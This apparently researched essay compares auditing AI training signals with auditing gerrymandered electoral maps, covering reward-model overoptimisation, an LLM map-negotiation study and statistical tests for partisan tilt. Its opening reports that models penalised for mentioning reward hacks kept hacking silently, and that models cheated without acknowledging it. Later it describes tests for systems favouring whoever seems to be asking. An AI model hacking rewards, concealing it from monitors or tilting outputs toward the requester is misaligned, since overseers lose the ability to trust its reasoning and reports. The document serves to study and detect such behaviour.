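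*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the details from Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The evidence comes from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, and the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Features of its solutions that tend to go with reward hacking became 26% more common. In a similar run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause.

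The 36.4% figure is the share of hacks that were silent, not the rate of hacking. Suppose a set of answers contained 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent. If hacks increased in proportion to the features that accompany them, the same number of answers would contain 126 at the end, about 46 silent and 80 open. Open hacks would have fallen by only about 10%, while silent ones quadrupled. The features don't count hacks directly, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that the penalty changed the model's vocabulary far more than its behaviour.

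METR warned in 2025 that punishing the cheats a monitor detects also rewards any cheats it misses. It suggested using the monitor to find loopholes, then closing them in the scoring program. A programmer can fix a flawed set of tests by adding the missing check, but a learned reward model is harder to fix because its errors are spread over millions of parameters.

Even when developers do not train on a model's reasoning, they cannot simply rely on it to reveal cheating. In AISI's tests, models often cheated without discussing it in their reasoning. In less than half of cases, they described what they had done as wrong when asked about it later.

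Compactness rules have a similar weakness. They penalise odd shapes, the best-known sign of a gerrymander, but Borodin and colleagues found extreme maps with more compact districts than the existing ones. Anyone can still count how many seats such a map would give a party on past votes. A silent hack may leave no equally clear evidence, especially if the only tests are ones the model has learned to pass.

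### No neutral set of answers

State law lists conditions that a map must meet, so it makes sense to ask for a random lawful map of Pennsylvania. It is much harder to define a random acceptable essay on the causes of the First World War. Rules about length and spelling would still allow an enormous amount of nonsense. A preference for compactness excludes most absurd maps, but there is no agreed list of rules that would do the same for essays.

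The nearest substitute is the model before the training in question. A developer can sample its answers and measure how far the trained model has moved from them, as Gao and colleagues did. But the starting model already has tendencies from its earlier training, perhaps including the one the auditor is looking for, so it is not neutral in the way that a program without party data is.

A high rank is also less suspicious in AI training than in redistricting. A map more tilted than 99.9% of neutral maps suggests that someone aimed for tilt, which the law may forbid. But training is meant to raise reward, so it may just have worked if an answer has a higher reward than 99.9% of the starting model's answers. The percentile test can show that selection took place, but in AI training that is already known. The auditor needs to know whether the selection improved the answers or exploited the grader.

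Distance from the starting model does not settle this question. Reinforcement learning moved Gao and colleagues' models much further than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement. They point out that a model can change in ways that affect neither score, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a lot. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, when the logged divergence was still below 0.01. The divergence may be averaged per word rather than per answer, so it is not directly comparable with Gao and colleagues' figures, but a developer watching it would have had little warning of the drop in accuracy.

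Limiting the distance may still help. Laidlaw and colleagues improved on their base policy by penalising unusual situations, while Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on divergence had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. The two findings are compatible, because stopping early can also leave a model better than it started. Gao and colleagues add that their result may depend heavily on the training settings.

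One idea from the random-change test carries over without a neutral set. An auditor can make small changes to an answer that should not affect its quality, such as adding an apology or a few irrelevant citations, and see whether the reward goes up. If adding an apology always raises the reward, that is clear evidence of a flaw in the reward. Unlike the test Pegden used in Pennsylvania, this check gives no p-value, because there is no reason to treat a trained model's answer as the kind of random draw the theorem requires.

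### Tasks with a right answer

All these differences make AI training signals harder to audit than a districting score, but there is one large difference in the other direction: some AI outputs can be checked by calculation alone. If an AI system gives a large number as the product of two smaller ones, anybody can multiply them to check. No calculation can settle whether Map C in Utah was fair, because the two sides had different ideas of fairness and could still disagree after agreeing on every number.

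Reinforcement learning has worked especially well on tasks of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) contrasts coding and mathematics, where a program can check solutions, with tasks such as choosing a new research direction. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports progress on tasks that are hard to score as well.

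Even when an answer can be checked, the checker may be flawed. Software tests, for example, cover only some inputs. A proof checker, which confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the ones before, comes much closer to the goal, because a proof that passes does establish the formal statement. But someone may have written down the wrong statement. Suppose a mathematician wants to know whether every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but leaves out "greater than 2". A system could correctly disprove the statement by pointing to the number 2, and the checker would accept the disproof. A person has to read the statement to notice the mistake, which is far less work than checking a long proof.

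The table shows how the main districting methods might apply to five kinds of training signal. The entries are inferences from the evidence on maps and on AI training.

| Signal | Comparison with a neutral baseline | Search for bad outputs that score well | Main thing to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, such as a fairness score | Works if written rules define the candidates | Works well, because the score is exact and cheap to calculate | Whether the formula matches the goal |
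| Software tests | Only a comparison with the starting model's programs | Works well with hidden tests as the second measure | Whether the agent can read or change the tests |
| Proof checker | Not needed to establish that a proof is correct | Useful for finding trivial proofs of a badly written statement | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Learned reward model | Only a comparison with the starting model's answers | Works on a saved version, with human judgement as the second measure | Unfamiliar answers, and updates since the last check |
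| Human rating | Only a comparison with the starting model's answers | Possible on a small scale, because each rating takes time | Answers that persuade the rater without being right |

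## Auditing a plan that an AI system has drawn

Mapmakers already rely on software, but by their own accounts, a person still decides where the lines go. Paul Mitchell, who drew California's new map, told Wang that nobody can ask an AI for the perfect map and get it. Mitchell started by talking with congressional and local party leaders, then drew several versions and used software to review them. The software might show that a draft has fewer Democratic districts than a mapmaker could achieve. A mapmaker can use that information to build a stronger gerrymander, so software can affect a map's partisan tilt even when a person draws every line.

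Press accounts can exaggerate what the software does. After an interview with Tyler Simko of the ALARM Project, Wang reports that AI can generate nearly all of Texas's possible maps within an hour. Texas has far too many possible maps for any program to list, so Simko's team draws a sample of thousands.

When Florida legislators of both parties asked who had drawn the map they adopted in 2026, a senior official working for Governor Ron DeSantis refused to say more. Wang does not report that an AI system drew it. Republicans already held 20 of the state's 28 seats, according to the Associated Press' *Florida Supreme Court rejects a challenge to a new redistricting map* (2026). The state's Supreme Court voted six to one to leave the map in place for the midterms and let an appeals court consider the merits first, according to CBS News' *Florida Supreme Court keeps new congressional redistricted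 maps in place for midterm* (2026). An auditor can test a finished map without knowing who drew it, because its populations, borders and likely seats are public. But the auditor can't ask an unknown mapmaker how many other maps they drew, or repeat the request that led to this one.

### Two language models divide a state

Researchers have tried giving language models a larger role. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agentmandering*, had two of them negotiate a map, one for the Republicans and one for the Democrats. Each had instructions to seek as much advantage for its party as the law allows. They take turns like this:

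1. A program uses recombination to draw 100 maps of the area that has no final districts yet, without regard to party.
2. One agent chooses the map it prefers.
3. The other agent picks one district from that map and freezes it, which makes it final.
4. The agents switch roles and repeat the process on the remaining area until every district is final.

The procedure comes from a 2017 proposal by Wesley Pegden, the mathematician who testified in Pennsylvania, and two colleagues. They proved that it produces fair results under certain assumptions. In their version a party can propose any lawful map, but the agents can choose only among 100 random ones, so the proofs do not automatically apply to the agents' version.

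Li and colleagues ran the agents on seven swing states, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for both sides. They compared the agents' maps with the existing maps and with maps from four samplers. Their main measure, which they call unfairness, is the share of residents whose preferred party lost in their district. In Pennsylvania, unfairness was 34.8% for the agents' maps, about 36.8% for the samplers' maps and 36.1% for the existing map. The agents' maps had lower unfairness than the samplers' maps in all seven states, and lower than the existing map in every state but Nevada.

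However, low unfairness is poor evidence of a fair map. In the invented state with evenly divided voters, the map that packs party A's voters (district shares of 80%, 43%, 43%, 42% and 42%) gives A one seat of five and has an unfairness of 38%. The map with shares of 60%, 55%, 51%, 44% and 40% gives A three seats and has an unfairness of 43.6%. Landslides leave fewer people on the losing side, so safe districts lower the score, even when they are packed. The paper's other partisan measure is the average margin across districts, which hardly depends on the lines. If turnout is equal across districts, that average is the statewide margin on every possible map. The tables do not include seat counts, which would have been more informative than either measure.

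Li and colleagues also emphasise stability, because the agents' results varied 100 to 1,000 times less than the samplers'. They credit the turn-taking, since agents that followed fixed rules were about as stable as the language models. But the figures are hard to believe. In Pennsylvania, the average population deviation was 0.484% over 10 runs and 0.411% over 50, but the reported standard deviation was about 0.0002 percentage points. The two averages are more than 300 standard deviations apart, which could not happen if single runs varied that little.

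Some of the election data also looks wrong. Joe Biden carried Michigan by almost three points in 2020, the election the study used, but the study's average margin for the state favours Republicans by about 2.4 points. The partisan figures for Michigan are nearly identical to those for North Carolina.

Using other language models made little difference. When the two sides used different models, the pairing of two small, cheap models had the lowest unfairness in four of the five states reported. The experiment shows that language models can carry out the procedure in under 30 seconds for most states, but it provides little evidence that the resulting maps are fair.

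### An audit in order

An auditor can apply the tests for human gerrymanders to an AI system's plan. They can also ask the system for a plan many times, which a legislature would not allow. The order of the steps matters because an auditor who has already seen the plan can make choices that favour or condemn it.

The auditor should therefore begin by writing down the rules, measures and past elections to use. This takes many decisions. Wisconsin's constitution asks for districts "in as compact form as practicable", but the state's highest court has never adopted a particular measure of compactness. Amunson, Becker and colleagues note in *The Promise of Computational Redistricting* that researchers have proposed dozens. Someone also has to decide whether to judge a map by its average district or its worst one. Each rule can be a limit that every map must meet, a goal to approach as closely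 as possible, or both. Fixing these choices in advance prevents anyone from choosing the measure on which the plan happens to do well, but it does not protect against a bad rule, such as Utah's partisan bias test.

The next step is a mechanical check that the plan assigns every precinct to exactly one district and keeps to the limits on population, contiguity and split counties. A language model that writes out a plan as text could easily leave out a precinct or assign it twice. People make basic mistakes too. In December 2023 the Wisconsin Supreme Court struck down the state's legislative maps because dozens of districts were in separate pieces. When the parties proposed replacements, Daryl DeFord, an expert for one party, gave the court's consultants software that could repeat the analysis of one map and run the same checks on all the others. These checks catch illegal plans but not gerrymanders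 that follow the written rules.

The auditor needs a neutral baseline. Someone other than the baseline's maker should check it, because faults like those in Utah's ensembles can change the audit's result. In *AI and Redistricting*, Tam Cho and Cain propose that scientific journals and a panel of the National Academy of Sciences vet each algorithm before courts rely on it. Courts would then assign experts at random from a vetted pool and, as far as possible, shield them from the details of the case.

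Randomly assigning experts would help, since the same experts tend to testify for the same party across cases. Shielding them is riskier, because an expert who saw only the general algorithm would have missed the instructions that left Salt Lake County out of one Utah program's count of county splits. Whoever checks a baseline needs its code, its settings and some of the maps. Even a perfect baseline won't expose a modest tilt, such as that of the best map out of 20.

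The auditor should also measure the plan on scores the system was not given. If the system was told to limit the mean-median difference, the auditor can count seats under several past elections and calculate the efficiency gap. This catches a plan that meets the limit but defeats the limit's purpose. But a language model may have read about all the well-known scores in training, and its plan may do well on several of them and still be lopsided. The auditor could also hold back data, for example by testing the plan on votes from an election held after the system finished training.

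Searching for the most seats each party could win under the same rules shows how much the seat count depends on the choice of plan. If the search finds maps that give party A anywhere from four to eight seats, a plan that gives it eight is at the extreme in A's favor. If every map it finds gives A seven or eight, the choice of plan hardly matters. The search can also disprove the claim that geography left no alternative, as several litigants in the Wisconsin lawsuit did by producing lawful maps that were much more balanced. But a plan in the middle of the range may still have been tilted on purpose.

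Making small random changes to a plan can reveal that a person or program tuned its lines, but this test would probably miss a system that works like the agents in *Agentmandering*. Those agents choose among maps and districts that a neutral program has already drawn, so there may be no fine tuning for the random changes to undo.

The auditor should next repeat the request with the party names swapped or removed, using the same version of the system, starting a new session each time, varying the wording and sending the requests in random order. This can reveal that the maps depend on who seems to be asking. This test misses a preference that affects every version of the request equally. The system may also guess the party from other clues, such as a legislator's name. The company that runs the system may also have given it instructions that the auditor can't see.

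Finally, the auditor should require a record of every candidate drawn and discarded, to catch anyone who picks a favourite from many neutral maps. Such a record could settle questions in cases like North Carolina's. After a court struck down the state's legislative maps in 2019, legislators ranked a large set of Jowei Chen's computer-drawn maps by traditional criteria and used a state lottery machine to choose one of the top five (Levin, 2023, *The Rise of the Hal-mander*). They then made some changes, such as separating incumbents who had landed in the same district. The final House map had fewer Democratic-leaning seats than about 95% of the simulated maps, yet the court accepted it.

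The tilt could have come from the ranking, the random draw or the later changes. An auditor could tell which by scoring the five finalists and comparing the winning map before and after the changes. A record is only useful if it is complete, but a mapmaker can always generate extra maps on another account. It would be safer for the company that runs the AI system to keep the record, but that would not cover a system running on the mapmaker's own computers.

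### Twelve maps out of twenty

Suppose an auditor asks an AI system 40 times for a lawful map of an invented state, giving the same rules each time. Half of the requests also mention that the map is for the leaders of party A, but none asks for an advantage. Party A wins every seat in 12 of the 20 maps from requests that mention it and in 1 of the other 20. In a baseline of 10,000 neutral maps, it wins every seat in 7.

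| Comparison | Chance of a result at least this extreme by luck | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Party named (12 of 20) and not named (1 of 20) | About 1 in 4,600 | Naming the party changes the maps |
| Party named (12 of 20) and baseline (7 in 10,000) | Less than 1 in 10^32 | These maps are not random draws from the baseline |
| Party not named (1 of 20) and baseline (7 in 10,000) | About 1 in 70 | Weak evidence that the system differs from the baseline even without a party name |

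If naming the party made no difference, the 13 all-A maps would be scattered at random among the 40 requests. There are about 12 billion ways to place them, and only about 2.6 million of those put 12 or more in the half that names A.

This is the most useful of the three results because it does not depend on the baseline, even though its odds are far less extreme than 1 in 10^32. Suppose the other side produces an ensemble in which 40% of the maps are all-A, as in one of the ensembles in the Utah case. Getting 12 or more all-A maps out of 20 would then happen by luck about 6% of the time, so the system's results would look nearly normal when the request named A. Its results would look unusual when the request named no party, because only one map was all-A. Naming the party made a large difference under either baseline.

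The calculation assumes that the 40 answers are separate pieces of evidence. If the system always returns the same map for the same wording, 20 identical requests provide no more evidence than one, so the wording should vary.

The result also doesn't show why the name matters. The system may have learned that people who mention a party usually want help for it, or it may favour A whenever politics comes up. Requests that name party B can help separate these explanations. If they also lead to many all-A maps, the system isn't simply trying to please whoever is asking. If they lead to more seats for B, it probably is. The auditor should compare average seat counts rather than count all-B maps, because geography may make it impossible for B to win every seat. None of these results would show that the system's developers intended the tilt.

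The single all-A map from a request that named nobody is harder to interpret. With 20 requests, a 95% confidence interval for the system's true rate runs from about 0.13% to 25%. The system may favor A even when a request names nobody, or it may follow the rules more loosely than the baseline program, for instance by splitting more counties. Another 500 requests would narrow the interval. They should produce about 0.35 all-A maps at the baseline rate, and 25 if the true rate is 5%.

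The true rate matters because a party can exploit it without naming itself in a request. If the rate is 5%, someone who sends 20 neutral requests has a 64% chance of getting at least one all-A map. They can then publish that map with the request that produced it, and only a record of the other 19 would expose the selection.

### Which other plans allow such an audit?

The full audit needs written rules that define the acceptable plans, a practical way to sample from them, and a calculable measure of the harm. School attendance zones meet all three requirements. Like districts, they divide a map into areas, with limits on how many pupils each school can take and how far pupils travel. An auditor could draw thousands of valid zone plans and check whether the AI system's plan separates rich and poor pupils more than nearly all of them.

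Delivery routes also have clear rules, since every parcel needs a van and no van can be overloaded. But random valid routes would be far too long to make a good baseline. The auditor could instead sample only sets of routes whose total length is within, say, 3% of the shortest found, then check whether the system's plan serves one neighbourhood late more often than these do.

Staff rotas may be the easiest case, because the auditor can swap the names of equally qualified people. Suppose four of ten nurses have to work on a holiday, and the system picks all four from the five most recent hires. There are 210 ways to choose four nurses from ten, and only 5 of them consist entirely of recent hires, so a fair lottery would produce this result about 2.4% of the time. One holiday is weak evidence, but the same pattern over a year would be hard to explain as luck. The hospital might have a good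 reason, such as a promise of holidays off to long-serving staff, and that should be among the written rules.

A business strategy, like an essay, has no neutral set of alternatives to compare it with, and it may take years to find out whether it was any good. Parts of the audit still work. If an AI system recommends a supplier, an auditor can swap the suppliers' names while keeping prices and delivery times the same, and can ask for the drafts that the system or its user discarded. These checks can reveal favouritism or selection among drafts, but they can't show that the strategy is unusual among reasonable ones.

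### Should the law let algorithms draw maps?

Amunson and colleagues argue for drawing maps by algorithm. They worked for the Wright petitioners, one of the groups that challenged Wisconsin's maps, so they are describing their own side's success. Their program searched for maps that met fixed limits while making districts more compact, splitting fewer counties and towns, and improving the balance between the parties. It looked for maps on which no goal could improve without another getting worse. People then chose among the best of these maps and made final adjustments by hand.

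The resulting Wright Map equalled or beat its five competitors on several criteria, though other maps were more compact or had more equal populations. Before the court chose a map, the Republican legislature enacted the Democratic governor's proposal, which removed most of the Republicans' advantage. One Republican senator explained, "We chose to be stabbed, so we can live to fight another day." Amunson and colleagues suggest that the prospect of the Wright Map pushed Republicans to enact the governor's proposal. That is plausible, but the court could also have chosen another proposal, so the Wright Map may have been only part of the reason.

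They also argue that judges should look at a map's measurable properties, not at the code or the mapmaker's intentions. A judge can measure a map without understanding the code that drew it, as a driver can time a car from 0 to 60 miles per hour without understanding its engine. In their view, an accidental gerrymander distorts representation just as a deliberate one does.

Wendy Tam Cho, who criticised Pegden's analysis in Pennsylvania, and Bruce Cain, a political scientist at Stanford, see more danger in the technology. They warn that partisans can use algorithms to validate gerrymanders "under the guise of science". They consider this worse than open partisanship, which the public at least recognises. Tam Cho writes elsewhere that redistricting technology has so far led only to exclusion and isolation of power, and she wants it to support public deliberation.

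The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Amunson and colleagues devote part of their article to "the illusion of neutrality" and accept that people must choose the goals and settle the trade-offs. They mention Matthew Petering, an engineering professor whose algorithm gave each criterion a fixed weight and produced a Wisconsin map very different from theirs. They also acknowledge that both political parties may learn to make maps that excel on every listed criterion and still preserve an imbalance.

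Whether a court needs to examine the method behind a map depends on how it uses the result. If the court is choosing a map to adopt, it can rely mostly on the map's properties, because the populations and borders are the same whoever drew them. It should still measure partisan balance with a different model from the one the mapmakers optimised. If a litigant offers an ensemble of maps as evidence of what is normal, the court needs to examine the method, because a biased program can produce thousands of maps that are individually lawful but together misrepresent what is normal. A court also needs to know how a map was made if the law forbids favouring a political party on purpose, as Utah's does.

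Levin is more worried about legislatures than courts. A legislature could use a seemingly neutral algorithm to hide a gerrymander, a practice Levin calls "hal-mandering" after the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Automation could also shift the fight to the choice of criteria and weights, or even to how the census collects its data.

Mexico has drawn its federal districts almost automatically since 1996. An independent institute uses an algorithm to produce a plan, and the political parties can respond with counterproposals that score better on the institute's published formula. After two rounds, the institute recommends a final plan, though Levin notes some doubt about whether it accepts only proposals that improve the score. Even if it does, a party can search all the plans that beat the current score for the one that helps it most. Its rivals can do the same, which limits the damage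 when the parties have equally good software.

Amunson and colleagues suggest a similar contest for American courts and commissions, with several rounds in which each side tries to improve on the others' maps. This contest would have the same weakness unless the judges also measured something the contestants had not been trying to improve.

The usual alternative is an independent commission, but Zhang (2021) argues that reformers cannot ensure that citizen commissioners are really independent, which threatens the commissions' legitimacy. An algorithm would not remove that problem, because someone still has to appoint the people who choose its goals.
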